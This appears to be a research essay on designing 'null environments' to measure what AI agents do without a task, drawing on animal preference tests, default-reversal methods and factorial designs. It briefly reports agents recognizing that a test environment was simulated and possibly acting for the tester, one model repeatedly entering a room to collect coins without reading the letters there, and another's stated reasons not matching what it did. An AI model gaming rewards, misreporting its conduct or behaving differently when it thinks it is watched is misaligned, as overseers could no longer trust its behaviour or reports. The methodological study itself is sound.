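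A related experiment shows more directly that what people do when bored depends on what is available. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, participants spent one hour-long session watching a documentary and another watching a single clip from it on repeat. During the repeated clip, those with free access to M&Ms ate more of them, and those who could give themselves shocks did so more readily.

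An almost empty computer with a code runner resembles the room with the button. In the logit model used earlier, cutting a list of eight equally attractive activities down to programming and stopping raises programming from 12.5 to 50 per cent of runs, even though the agent's leanings stay the same.

*Read and Ignore* tested agents in a nearly empty sandbox with seven actions: five for files and folders, one for running Python code and one for finishing. This kind of environment can show whether an agent acts when it has little to work with and what it does with a particular tool, but not whether it would choose that tool over music or drawing. Providing a code runner also doesn't guarantee that an agent will program. In the workspaces with records, which had the same seven actions, agents ran code in only 3.0 per cent of turns.

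### Balanced environments

A balanced environment offers real alternatives to programming, but the experimenter has to decide what should be equal across activities. Two activities with one tool each may still take different numbers of steps, and two with equally long descriptions may return very different feedback.

The list of activities is also a source of bias. Suppose it has eight activities, including essay writing, reading, conversation and programming. An agent that picks at random will choose one of the first three, which all involve prose, in three eighths of runs and programming in one eighth. If the experimenter splits programming into games, data analysis and web pages and combines the prose activities into one, the agent will choose programming more often than prose.

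Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, notes that most choice tests with animals assume that preferences don't depend on which options are present. The logit calculation above makes a similar assumption. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, argue that options offered together always influence each other to some extent. They cite an experiment in which mice drank more in total when they had more bottles. More tools could similarly make an agent more active overall, so the share of runs in which it does nothing may depend on how many tools it is offered.

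Pfefferle and colleagues suggest testing options in pairs and combining the results. Eight activities make 28 pairs. Testing each pair in both orders, with ten runs per order, would take 560 runs. That would cost about $28 at the five cents a run reported in *Read and Ignore*, although larger models would cost more. Testing in pairs reduces the influence of other options but forces a narrower choice, so an experimenter might use both pairs and the full list.

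An even split between options can be hard to interpret. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze, the same mice visited the two drinks equally often and rarely drank either, so the researchers who ran the test concluded that the maze was unsuitable for measuring this preference. Likewise, an agent that tries every tool equally often may have no preference among the activities, or it may just be inspecting the tools.

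A balanced environment can therefore show what an agent chooses when the known differences in ease are small, though differences that nobody has measured may remain.

### A varied set of environments

Two experiments on pigs show why one carefully built environment may not be enough. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) compares two tests of whether sows prefer a narrow or a wide space for giving birth. In one test, the sows tended to use the narrowest of three stalls, but in the other they strongly preferred the widest.

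The stalls in the first test had solid side walls, which made the narrow one better at hiding a sow, and open ends, which let her walk straight through. In the second test, she had to back out. Either difference could explain the opposite results. Fraser and Matthews recommend "constructive replication", which means repeating an experiment's main features with somewhat different methods.

An experimenter could run the same model in a writing studio, a music room, a library and a programming workstation. If the agent mostly programs in all four, no single environment's tools or files can explain it. But a bias that all four share, such as requiring tool calls in the same format, would still affect every result. This design can show whether a choice holds across different environments, but a single balanced environment is more useful for comparing many activities under the same conditions.

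### Limited options, familiarity and short trials

Animal welfare researchers have used preference tests since the early 1970s and have run into several problems that also apply to agents. In one early series, Marian Dawkins gave hens free access to cages and larger pens for 12 hours, and the hens spent a lot of time in the cages. She then used a T-shaped maze in which each choice led to five minutes in a cage or an outdoor run, and the hens tended to choose the run. Ian Duncan soon criticised such tests, others followed, and researchers have since made major changes to how they conduct and interpret them.

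One problem is limited options. NC3Rs' *Evaluating enrichment approach 2 preference tests* warns that animals can choose only from what they are offered, and may simply pick whatever reduces their discomfort most. Similarly, an agent that chooses writing essays over sorting log files may have no particular inclination towards essays. Giving the agent a way to stop helps, as does letting it request missing options. If several agents ask for a chess board, the experimenter learns that the list was too short.

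Familiarity can also distort a choice. According to Fraser and Matthews, hens from cages tended at first to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but a few minutes in the run changed this. Sows used to concrete floors strongly preferred them at first to metal and plastic ones, and this preference weakened only after several weeks.

To reduce the effect of familiarity, an experimenter could have the harness demonstrate every tool once, in random order, before the agent makes its first choice. Pfefferle and colleagues similarly gave mice access to each liquid for 24 hours before testing. Eder and colleagues let one group of people feel every type of shock beforehand, and 79.7 per cent of that group later shocked themselves, compared with 88.6 per cent in an earlier study without this step.

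That comparison is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.026 matches a calculation that treats the earlier 88.6 per cent as exact. Allowing for chance variation in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.08. The participants also weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

Demonstrations would probably help agents less than experience helped the hens. A model's weights don't change during a run, so a demonstration of one tune can't make up for training on far more code than music. The demonstrations are also cues, so they should be equally short and plain.

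Short trials cause a different problem, because the first choice may reflect novelty. Eder and colleagues found that people pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes. *A history-based method to estimate animal preference* recommends combining successive tests over days, since an animal's choices can differ between them. For agents, this means recording later choices as well as the first, and starting many fresh runs. Counting the steps each activity takes would be misleading, because an essay may take ten steps and stopping always takes one.

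A longer test may also show that a preference varies with circumstances. Pigs are strongly attracted to straw for foraging, but whether they choose to rest on it depends on the temperature. Fraser and Matthews therefore recommend studying what a preference depends on instead of asking only whether pigs prefer straw. An agent might similarly prefer to program when it has data to analyse and to write when it has just read a story.

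### A specification

The following specification for a null environment is a proposal, though researchers have tried some of its parts separately with agents. Li and colleagues varied the order of tools, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled tool names and descriptions, and *Read and Ignore* tested short open prompts. The proposal also includes matching the tools for very different activities, as described next.

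The experimenter first chooses the activities and gives each a single tool. Here, all the descriptions have eight words and the same structure. Each row lists interchangeable names, and the harness picks one at random for each run.

| Activity | Possible names | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | program, code, script | Takes a program and returns what it prints. |
| Essay writing | write, essay, draft | Takes an essay and returns the saved text. |
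| Composing music | compose, music, tune | Takes some notes and returns the finished tune. |
| Drawing | draw, sketch, picture | Takes some shapes and returns the finished picture. |
| Reading | read, browse, library | Takes a subject and returns a short text. |
| Conversation | talk, chat, message | Takes a message and returns the operator's reply. |
| Doing nothing | pass, rest, wait | Takes no input and starts the next round. |
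| Stopping | stop, end, leave | Takes no input and ends the whole session. |

Each activity gives a first result after one call. A round is one model output and the action that follows. If the model accepts images and sound, the drawing and music tools return them. Otherwise they return a description or written notes, and the experimenter should treat those two activities as harder to compare.

#### Feedback and persistence

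Feedback is harder to equalise than the number of steps, because only programs return error messages. After every call, the harness could return the agent's work with one factual sentence about it, such as how many words, notes or lines it contains. To check this before the main experiment, the experimenter could assign each activity as a task and count how many further calls typically follow the first. If programming leads to six more calls and drawing to one, the feedback is still unequal.

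All the agent's work, whatever its form, should remain available until the session ends. The harness should then delete everything before the next session, so that one early program doesn't lead to a series of programming sessions.

#### Order and names

The harness can list the tools in eight orders, so that each tool appears once in every position. This matters because listing an email tool first raised its utility by 0.71 to 2.46 for four of the models that Li and colleagues tested. If the same increase applied to one of eight equally attractive activities, its share of choices would rise from 12.5 per cent to between 23 and 63 per cent.

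Changing the order of the tools spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it. If programming has a utility of 1 and the other seven activities have 0, the agent programs in 28 per cent of runs when there is no order effect. If being listed first adds 2.46 to an activity's utility, the average over the eight orders falls to 22 per cent. A strong order effect can therefore make a real leaning towards programming look weaker.

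#### Prompt and harness

The prompt should avoid naming any activity. One possible version is:

> You have no task in this session. Several tools are available, and you may use any of them or none. The session ends after 40 rounds, or sooner if you choose.

This prompt leaves out words such as "explore", "create" and "continue", which encourage activity. Szeider's prompt included an instruction to explore, as did one of the open-ended prompts in *Read and Ignore*: "Explore the environment and decide what to do." Because wording had such a large effect in that study, the experimenter should use several versions of the prompt.

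The null environment needs a plain harness instead of a coding product such as Claude Code or Codex. It should start without project folders, sample scripts or notes from earlier sessions. The reading tool needs a collection of texts that covers many subjects and contains no more about computing than about music or gardening.

A harness can influence an agent in less obvious ways. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, the program notified an agent when its reflections became too similar to earlier ones. Szeider reports that these notifications were rare in runs of ten cycles, but in longer runs they could discourage an agent from staying with one subject.

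In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was limited to 1,200 output tokens at a time and Claude Opus 4.1 to 4,096. A low limit could cut off a long essay or program but leave room for a short tune. The null environment should use the same generous limit for every model.

#### Idleness and questions

The environment should not penalize the agent for doing nothing. If the agent passes, the harness starts the next round without a reminder, a warning or a comment about unused time. If the agent stops, the harness doesn't restart it. A plain reply without a tool call also counts as a valid round, but observers should record it separately from a pass, since the agent may have used the reply to write a poem.

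Separate tools for passing a turn and ending the run would make inactivity easier to interpret. Agents in *Read and Ignore* could call a finish action, but in 80.3 per cent of open-ended runs with records they wrote no file and continued until they reached a limit. In another 2.7 per cent, they read at least five of the records, wrote nothing and finished. A pass tool would let an agent do nothing without filling its turns with rereading.

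The conversation tool also lets the agent ask questions, which the agents in *Read and Ignore* couldn't do. The operator answers factual questions about the session, keeps replies short, and doesn't praise work or suggest activities. If the agent asks for a task, the operator says there isn't one. Observers count these requests separately from other conversation.

Whether agents ask for a task may depend on the environment. In *Read and Ignore*, agents said they needed an instruction in 32.4 per cent of open-ended runs with records but in only 1.2 per cent of runs in the almost empty sandbox. Files that look like someone's work may suggest that someone has a job for the agent, so the reading collection shouldn't include unfinished forms or reports awaiting a decision.

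### Biases that remain

Even this environment would favour some activities. Some biases come from how agents work, so better tools and prompts can't fully remove them. But an experimenter can estimate how much these biases matter by changing one thing at a time.

#### Tool calls resemble code

The agents in *Read and Ignore* wrote every action in JSON, a format that programmers use to exchange data. An agent using such a format must write something that looks like code even to draw, which may make it more likely to write more code.

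Animal researchers have faced a similar problem. Fraser and Matthews describe an experiment in which hens had to peck a key to enlarge their cage. Hens naturally peck for food but walk to reach a new area, so their pecking may not have reflected how much they wanted the space.

One check is a no-tool control, in which the model receives a similar prompt that doesn't mention tools and answers in ordinary text. If it still writes programs, the tool-call format can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have already seen agents write programs in runs without a code runner. For example, one of Szeider's o3 agents wrote a Python script that it couldn't run.

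The no-tool control removes both the tools and their format, so it can't separate their effects. Another version could keep the same tools but let the agent state its choice in a plain sentence, which the harness would turn into a call. If the agent behaved differently in this version than in the standard one, that would suggest the format affects its behavior.

#### Text is the easiest medium

A language model can write an essay directly, but it may have to describe a picture as a list of coordinates. An agent might therefore make few drawings because it draws badly or because drawing takes too much work. This bias toward text favours essays as well as programs, so an environment without programming tools still wouldn't be neutral.

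The experimenter could check for this by assigning each activity in separate runs and measuring how often the agent completes it. *Read and Ignore* used an assigned summary for this comparison, but only for one kind of work. If an agent completes 95 per cent of assigned essays and 40 per cent of assigned drawings, its free choices between them are weak evidence of preference. Using a model that can produce images and sound directly would make the test fairer.

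#### One tool can change the rest

Including the programming tool could affect other activities. An agent might use it to draw a picture or generate a tune, and its description might make the whole session seem technical. The experimenter can test this by running two groups of agents that are identical except that one lacks the tool, much as Engländer and colleagues did with a file editor.

If the other seven activities keep the same proportions when the programming tool is removed, the tool probably has little effect on how agents choose between them. If drawing increases far more than reading, some agents may have been using programs to draw.

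A related proposal is to add a full terminal only after the agent has spent 20 rounds with the other activities. If the agent then abandons a half-finished story to program, the terminal strongly attracts it even when it is doing something else. But the agent may also try the terminal because it is new, as people may have tried the shock buttons. In other runs, the experimenter should therefore add a drawing or music tool at the same point.

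#### The loop demands output

Because the harness calls the model every round, even doing nothing requires an output, such as a call to the pass tool. A person who does nothing for an hour doesn't have to keep choosing to do nothing. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of starting an activity in each round will start at least one in about 87 per cent of 40-round sessions (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). An observer could mistake this for a strong tendency to stay busy.

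Designers could use this environment to test how much of an agent's activity depends on the harness calling it again. They could vary the number of rounds, or end the session after each round unless the agent asks to continue. If activity falls sharply when agents must ask to continue, much of it probably depended on the repeated calls.

#### The agent may think it is being tested

An agent that recognises a test might do what it thinks the tester wants. Chopra's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two exploratory runs on an imitation Ubuntu computer, where a second language model invented the results of commands, web searches and emails. The agents had a task, which was to earn money before they ran out of tokens and "died". Within the first few turns, both agents correctly described the environment as simulated in their reasoning.

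Chopra then added a statement that the agent was in the real world. The agent still described the tools in its reasoning as presumably simulated, and Chopra concluded that the statement had encouraged the suspicion. The evidence for this is weak, since the earlier agents had been suspicious without the statement. Still, such a statement may fail to reassure an agent. The threat of death could also have made the situation seem artificial, so these results may not apply to a session without a task.

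A null environment could also cause suspicion because it is more uniform than an ordinary computer. Eight matched tools with eight-word descriptions look like an experiment. Adding realistic detail would reduce the suspicion but bring back cues that favour particular activities.

The prompt should not say whether the session is real. Experimenters can search the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test, although the agent may not write down everything that affects its choices. After the session, they can give the model a copy of the agent's full context and ask what the session was for. Asking afterward can't change the agent's choices, but the question itself may suggest a test.

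A stronger check would randomly assign half the agents a prompt that describes the session as a study of what agents do without a task. If both groups choose similar activities, knowing about the study probably has little effect. If they differ, the experimenter should report both results, since agents in the other group may have guessed that they were being studied.

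## Testing whether a choice survives a reversed default

Even a carefully balanced environment may have unmeasured biases. Instead of trying to remove every bias, an experimenter can correct for a known one, or build two setups with opposite biases and see which choices persist in both.

### Use compared with availability

Ecologists face a similar problem when they study which habitats an animal prefers. A deer that spends most of its time in forest may simply live where there is a lot of forest. The selection ratio corrects for this:

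selection ratio = share of use / share of what is available

A ratio above 1 means that the animal uses a habitat more than its availability alone would predict.

Suppose an agent has eight tools, six of which are for programming, and it programs in 80 per cent of runs. The selection ratio is 0.80 / 0.75 = 1.07, so the agent programs only slightly more often than it would if it picked tools at random. But with so many programming tools, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, even if the agent programs in every run.

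The result also depends on what the experimenter counts as available. Suppose one of the other two tools is for writing and the other is for conversation. If the experimenter counts activities instead of tools, programming is one of three and its ratio is 2.4. If doing nothing counts as a fourth activity, the ratio is 3.2. So the same 80 per cent can look like near indifference or a strong preference. *The interpretation of habitat preference metrics under use–availability designs* (2010) points out that in studies of animals, measured preference also depends on the sample of available habitat as well as the sample of use.

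*The comparison of usage and availability measurements for evaluating resource preference* (Johnson, 1980) proposed using ranks, which give comparable results whether or not a researcher includes a doubtful option. Suppose the agent writes in 15 per cent of runs and converses in 5 per cent. It never uses the computer's eight tools for changing settings, and the experimenter isn't sure whether to count them as options.

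| Activity | Tools | Share of runs (%) | Ratio without settings tools | Ratio with settings tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 6 | 80 | 1.07 | 2.13 |
| Writing | 1 | 15 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Conversation | 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Including the settings tools doubles every ratio. The experimenter can instead rank the activities by use and by availability, then subtract the availability rank from the use rank. A lower score means a stronger preference. Without the settings tools, writing scores −0.5, programming 0 and conversation 0.5. With them, the scores are −1.5, −1 and −0.5. Writing is the strongest preference both times, even though the agent mostly programs.

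These methods correct only for how many tools serve each activity. They don't correct for the effort an activity takes, the feedback it gives or the cues that prompt it, which can matter more than the number of tools and are hard to measure on one scale. Reversing the default avoids having to weigh each of these separately.

### The same choice under every default

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) defines a frame as a feature of the situation that can affect a choice but is irrelevant to the person's preferences, such as the order of the options or which option is the default. The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a strict criterion for choices that depend on the frame, by which a person clearly prefers an option if they choose it under every frame.

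For an agent, the two frames could be two versions of a computer, one where the session opens in a code editor and one where it opens in a writing program. In both, the agent can switch to the other program with a single call.

Applied strictly, the criterion is too demanding for a language model, because a single exception in a thousand runs would rule out a preference. The working definition of an autonomous preference requires only that the agent choose one activity more often than the other under both defaults.

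Goldin and Reck point out two other limitations. Researchers often see each person choose under only one frame, so they can't tell who would have chosen consistently. The criterion also gives no information about people whose choices change with the frame.

### Estimating how often the default decides

Goldin and Reck's method estimates how many people would make the same choice under either default, even when each person chooses only once. For agents, let T be the share of runs in which the agent programs when programming is the default, and W the share in which it programs when writing is the default. The method assumes that the experimenter assigns runs to the two defaults at random, and that making an activity the default never turns an agent away from it.

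Each run then belongs to one of three groups: the agent would program under either default, write under either default, or follow whichever default it was given.

When writing is the default, only the first group programs, so that group's share is W. When programming is the default, only the second group writes, so its share is 1 − T. Therefore:

share unaffected by the default = W + 1 − T

share of these that favour programming = W / (W + 1 − T)

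Suppose the agent programs in 92 per cent of runs when programming is the default and in 30 per cent when writing is. The agent still writes in 8 per cent of runs when programming is the default, so the default leaves 30 + 8 = 38 per cent of runs unaffected and determines the choice in the other 62 per cent. The agent chooses programming in 30 / 38 = 79 per cent of the unaffected runs.

This model leans towards programming, because agents switch away from a writing default far more often than from a programming default. But this is not an autonomous preference, since the model still mostly writes when writing is the default.

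The estimate depends heavily on the few runs in which the agent goes against the stronger default. With 100 runs under each default, the agent would write in only about eight of the runs where programming was the default. A rough 95 per cent interval for the 79 per cent figure is therefore 67 to 91 per cent.

Goldin and Reck tested the method on pension enrolment at a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's plan. After that, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1 per cent under the first policy and 85.9 per cent under the second. According to the formulas, the default did not affect 63.2 per cent of employees, and 77.7 per cent of that group preferred to enrol. A test that required a majority under both policies would have found no preference for enrolling, because participation under the first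 policy was less than one percentage point short of a majority.

### What the estimate leaves unknown

The method doesn't identify what the affected group would prefer. If the assumptions hold, the share of all employees who preferred to enrol could be anywhere between 49.1 and 85.9 per cent. In the agent example, the equivalent range is 30 to 92 per cent.

Narrowing this range requires further assumptions. When Goldin and Reck assumed that affected and unaffected employees of the same age, sex, race and pay had similar preferences, they estimated that 70.9 per cent of the affected employees preferred to enrol. When they assumed instead that employees followed the default because the choice mattered little to them, the estimate fell to 56.1 per cent.

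Experimenters can learn more by varying the strength of the default. Goldin and Reck suggest changing something that affects how easily a frame sways people but not what they prefer, such as time pressure. With agents, an experimenter could make switching easier, for example by showing the switch command in every round.

Suppose this changes the programming rates from 92 and 30 per cent to 84 and 48 per cent. The unaffected share rises from 38 to 64 per cent. Runs that program under either default make up 18 of the additional 26 points (69 per cent), compared with 30 of the original 38 (79 per cent). The runs that only the stronger default could sway therefore favour programming less than the runs it left unaffected.

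### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that the default doesn't change which activity the agent prefers. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes which is more appealing. Similarly, if the writing version of the computer includes a reader waiting for a story, the agent has a reason to write that it lacks in the other version. So the two versions should differ only in what opens first and which activity takes an extra call.

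An agent might also treat the default as a sign of what the operator wants. Goldin and Reck considered a similar possibility, that employees take automatic enrolment as advice from their employer. They found it unlikely, partly because employees hired earlier didn't move their contributions to the new default rate. An experimenter could tell half the agents that the opening program was chosen at random. If those agents leave the default more often than the others, the others were probably treating it partly as an instruction.

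Random assignment is easy with agents, but the experimenter has to run the two versions over the same period. Otherwise, a change between sets of runs, like Llama's in *Read and Ignore*, could look like an effect of the default.

The method also assumes that a choice made under both defaults reflects a preference. This fails if the same bias affects the choice under both. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who would decline to save under either default only because they overvalue having money now. The method would likewise count an agent as preferring programming if it programmed under both defaults because every tool call resembles code.

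Finally, some agents might do the opposite of whatever the default suggests, perhaps because they suspect a test. The method would misclassify them as unaffected. Because random assignment splits them evenly between the two defaults, half would seem to favour each activity, which pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent. Suppose 5 per cent of runs in the example go against the default in this way. Then only 28 per cent of runs are truly unaffected, and 89 per cent of those favour programming. If such runs exist, the original 79 per cent is therefore a lower bound.

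The possible range for all runs also widens from 30–92 per cent to 22–100 per cent. In extreme cases, most people can choose one option under both frames even though most prefer the other.

### Runs as a population of choosers

The pension estimate describes many people, each with their own preferences, whereas repeated runs of one model all sample from the same probability distribution. An agent may therefore program in one run and write in the next even though the model hasn't changed.

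This makes it unclear what it means for a single run to be unaffected. One interpretation is that the same random draw would decide the run under either default. A draw that led to programming against the writing default would then also lead to programming when programming is the default, which gives the 38 per cent above. If the draws are independent instead, two runs, one under each default, end in the same activity 33 per cent of the time (0.92 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.70), and in 83 per cent of those matching pairs both runs produce programs. The programming rates are the same under both interpretations, so the data can't be used to tell which is right.

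The formula can also exaggerate a leaning. In the logit model used earlier, rates of 92 and 30 per cent fit a model whose own utility for programming is about 0.8 higher than for writing, with each default adding about 1.6 to the utility of the activity it favours. In a setup that favoured neither activity, this model would program in 69 per cent of runs, whereas the formula gives 79 per cent for unaffected runs. This calculation assumes the two defaults are equally strong, which an experimenter would need to check.

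A set of different starting contexts resembles a population more closely. An experimenter could write 200 opening prompts that vary in wording and background, set the temperature close to zero so that each prompt gives a nearly fixed choice, and run every prompt under both defaults. The experimenter could then count how many prompts lead to the same activity both times, without assuming that making an activity the default never makes the agent less likely to choose it.

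This test is easier to run with agents than with people. A person's choice under one frame may affect their choice under the next, whereas an agent with a fresh context and clean files has no record of its earlier choice. The result would still depend on the experimenter's prompts, so it wouldn't describe every situation the model might face.

### What an agent gives up to keep an option

Reversing the default shows whether a choice persists, but not how much it would take to change it. Animal researchers measure this by making an option harder to reach, for example by putting food behind a weighted door that the animal must push through. Similar tests for agents can add a penalty to the favoured option or a reward to the others.

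In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested three Claude models in a virtual environment with four rooms and a hallway. Each room held 20 letters addressed to the agent. One room's letters were about topics the model had said it was interested in. The letters in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms and letters in every session.

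Each agent first toured all four rooms and saw the beginning of every letter, so it knew its options. It could then move between rooms, read letters or wait, and it replied to every letter it read. The only description of its role was that it was an AI agent reading letters.

In the free condition, moving between rooms cost nothing. In the other two conditions, a new rule took effect after the agent had read four letters. The cost condition gave the agent 200 coins and charged 20 to enter the room with its stated interests, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. The reward condition instead paid the agent 2 coins for entering the room with its stated interests, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism.

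Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table gives the average percentage of letters that came from the room of stated interests. An even split would be 25 per cent.

| Model | Free | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 28 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 | 27 | 19 |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured this room when entry was free, while Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite. Opus 4's preference also seems more resistant to incentives. Its declines are small relative to the variation between sessions, so they could be due to chance. Sonnet 4's fall from 55 to 28 per cent is too large for that, but some of it may not be a response to cost, because the model often got stuck in loops in the cost condition. Tagliabue and Dung think the setup may have caused these loops.

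In the free condition, coding problems made up 18 per cent of the letters that each of the two Claude 4 models read, less than an even share. This is fairly good evidence that these models don't always turn to programming when they have an attractive alternative. But they were answering coding problems as letters, without the quick feedback of a terminal, and the researchers had tailored one of the alternatives to the model's stated interests.

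#### Coins that may not matter

Tagliabue and Dung argue that continuing to visit the most expensive room suggests a strong preference, since people usually buy less of something when its price rises. This argument is weak because the coins had no stated use. Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins in all eight cost sessions with a recorded balance, so it was never close to running out. Agents also paid only to enter a room, so they could pay once and read all 20 letters. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they don't know what significance the models gave the coins.

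The reward condition had a related problem, because agents could collect coins without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room of criticism, and earned an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. In one session, Opus 4 wrote that it needed to resist accumulating coins, then spent the rest of the time in the hallway, except when it entered one room and read no letters. Tagliabue and Dung take such differences as evidence that the content of the letters still affected some models. That is plausible, but the models may also have differed in how well they understood the rules, since both Claude 4 models made basic mistakes about the coins.

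#### Using steps as a price

Requiring extra steps may be a better way to discourage an activity than charging coins. If a session has a fixed number of rounds, every step used to reach one activity leaves less time for the others. The experimenter could vary how many extra calls the agent must make before it can program, and find the number at which it programs and writes equally often.

In the earlier example, the model's own utility for programming was about 0.8 higher than for writing. If each extra call lowered the utility of programming by 0.2, an agent in a setup that favours neither activity would program in 69 per cent of runs with no extra calls, 50 per cent with four and 31 per cent with eight. About four extra calls would therefore cancel the model's own leaning. Cancelling the default, which added about 1.6, would take about eight, so the default is roughly twice as strong.

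This test works only if having to make extra calls deters the agent. Wang and colleagues found an aversion to tedium, so an extra call may not have the same effect in every activity. An experimenter could check the effect first by adding calls to one of two otherwise identical activities.

### Task preferences in Anthropic's tests

AI companies have also tested their models' preferences, using far more options but asking only about assigned tasks. Anthropic included such a test in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of the results, the company had models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks, then checked which task features predicted their choices.

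Across all models, the strongest predictors of which tasks a model chose were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were judged to be. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. They were also the first to show a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, so the model tended to choose complex tasks that involved exploring independently. Newer models have followed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the model welfare assessment that Anthropic published in November.

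These results suggest another explanation for why agents program in task-free runs. A terminal and an empty folder allow difficult, open-ended work, so a model that favours such work might program without particularly preferring code. An experimenter could test this by offering the agent a choice between a hard essay and an easy program, then between an easy essay and a hard program. If the agent picks the harder option both times, difficulty matters more than the medium.

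It's less clear how the preference for helpful tasks applies when nobody has asked for help. An agent might ask for a task, build something it expects the operator to find useful, or do something unrelated. Preferences between assigned tasks are therefore only indirect evidence of what a model will do when it has no task. A pairwise choice shows which option the model picks, but not how much effort it would spend to get it.

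### What models say and what they choose

Asking a model what it prefers is much quicker than running an agent for hours, but the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Before the room experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave each model three open-ended prompts 100 times each and had another model extract keywords from the replies. When they invited Sonnet 4 to talk about anything it liked, "communication" came up 53 times and "consciousness" 25 times. When they asked what it would most like to talk about or work on, "consciousness" came up 80 times. Opus 4's topics shifted from liminal spaces, such as tidal pools, to consciousness and understanding.

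The two Claude 4 models' behaviour mostly matched these statements. In the free condition, Opus 4 started with the room devoted to its stated interests in nine of ten sessions, and Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. Sonnet 3.7 did so in only four, even though it had also named interests. Tagliabue and Dung describe the correlations between statements and behaviour as reliable but don't give a coefficient.

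The match may also simply reflect a preference for open-ended questions over the coding problems, chores and criticism in the other rooms, whatever interests the model had stated. Adding a room of similar questions on topics the model hadn't mentioned would help separate these explanations.

Some of the agent's statements didn't match what it did. Sonnet 4 sometimes announced that it would visit a different room, then kept reading in the same one. In one session of the reward condition, it collected 1,162 coins and said it had returned to the room of criticism because it was drawn to voices that questioned its authenticity, but by then it had stopped reading the letters there.

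A second experiment gives stronger evidence that self-reports depend on presentation. Tagliabue and Dung adapted a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. They gave each item to a fresh instance of the model and added up the answers, so the total could range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 in the standard version and 204 when it had to put its answer in a code block. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate a fictional dialogue about self-doubt.

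Within each version, the totals varied little, with a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 points in both Opus 4 conditions. A model can therefore give consistent answers to one version of a question and clearly different answers to another, which repeating a single version many times wouldn't reveal. The questionnaire didn't ask about activities, but an experimenter could test those preferences the same way, by asking a model whether it would rather program or write, both after a programming session and after a writing session.

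Training can also determine whether a model reports preferences at all. Most of the other models that Tagliabue and Dung tried refused the questionnaire, some almost every time. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional or introspective terms. If so, a refusal isn't evidence that a model lacks preferences, just as trained enthusiasm for coding wouldn't be evidence that a model prefers coding.

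Measurements of a model's internal activity might be a further check. *Section 5*, another part of the outside summary of Anthropic's assessment, reports that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with its internal representations of emotion, and that its self-reports were more robust to nudging than those of earlier models. These findings make it less likely that the answers were arbitrary, but training could have shaped both the answers and the internal representations. The correlation also doesn't show that the model would act on those preferences.

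An autonomous preference is a pattern of choice, so agents' choices under reversed defaults are more direct evidence of one than the model's statements. Those statements are still useful for deciding which activities to offer. If a model's statements repeatedly express interest in discussing consciousness, an experiment that offers only code and spreadsheets can't show whether it would choose to do so.

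## Dividing the variation between model and setup

Reversing a default compares two setups for one model. To estimate how much of the variation between runs comes from the model and how much from the setup, an experimenter needs to run each of several models in each of several setups.

### Crossing models with setups

A factorial experiment varies several things, called factors, and tests every combination of their values. For agents, the factors could be the model, the environment, the harness and the wording of the prompt. The experimenter runs each combination several times with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random draws.

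Suppose models A and B each run in a terminal and in a writing studio. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model writes code.

| | Terminal | Studio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Average | 90 | 30 | 60 |

A main effect is the distance between the average for one model or environment and the overall average, here 60. It is +10 for model A and +30 for the terminal. If these effects simply added up, A would program in 60 + 10 + 30 = 100 per cent of its terminal runs. It actually does so in 90 per cent, and the difference of −10 is the interaction between A and the terminal. In general,

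y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

where y is the outcome of a run, μ is the overall average, α is the model's effect, β is the environment's effect, γ is their interaction, and ε is noise, the difference between this run and the average for its combination.

To turn the effects into shares, the experimenter squares each one and adds up the squares over all the combinations. In the example, the environment contributes 4 × 30² = 3,600, the model 4 × 10² = 400, and the interaction 400. The environment accounts for 82 per cent of this sum of squares, and the model and the interaction for 9 per cent each. The parts add up exactly to the total as long as every combination has the same number of runs.

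These are shares of the variation between the four rates. Single runs vary much more, because model A in the studio may program in one run and not in the next. If each run counts as 1 or 0, noise accounts for 54 per cent of the variation between runs, the environment for about 38 per cent, and the model and the interaction for 4 per cent each. So the environment can explain 82 per cent of the variation between rates and about 38 per cent of the variation between runs in the same data.

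Factorial experiments use runs efficiently. Four models, four environments, two harnesses, three prompts and ten runs of each combination make 960 runs, or about $48 at the price per run in *Read and Ignore*. With only ten runs, the rate for a single combination has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. But each environment has 240 runs, so the standard error of the difference between two environments is at most 4.6 points. Interactions are harder to measure. Testing whether that difference is larger for one model than for another requires comparing four groups of 60 runs, and the standard error can reach 13 points.

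### Ten models in two kinds of workspace

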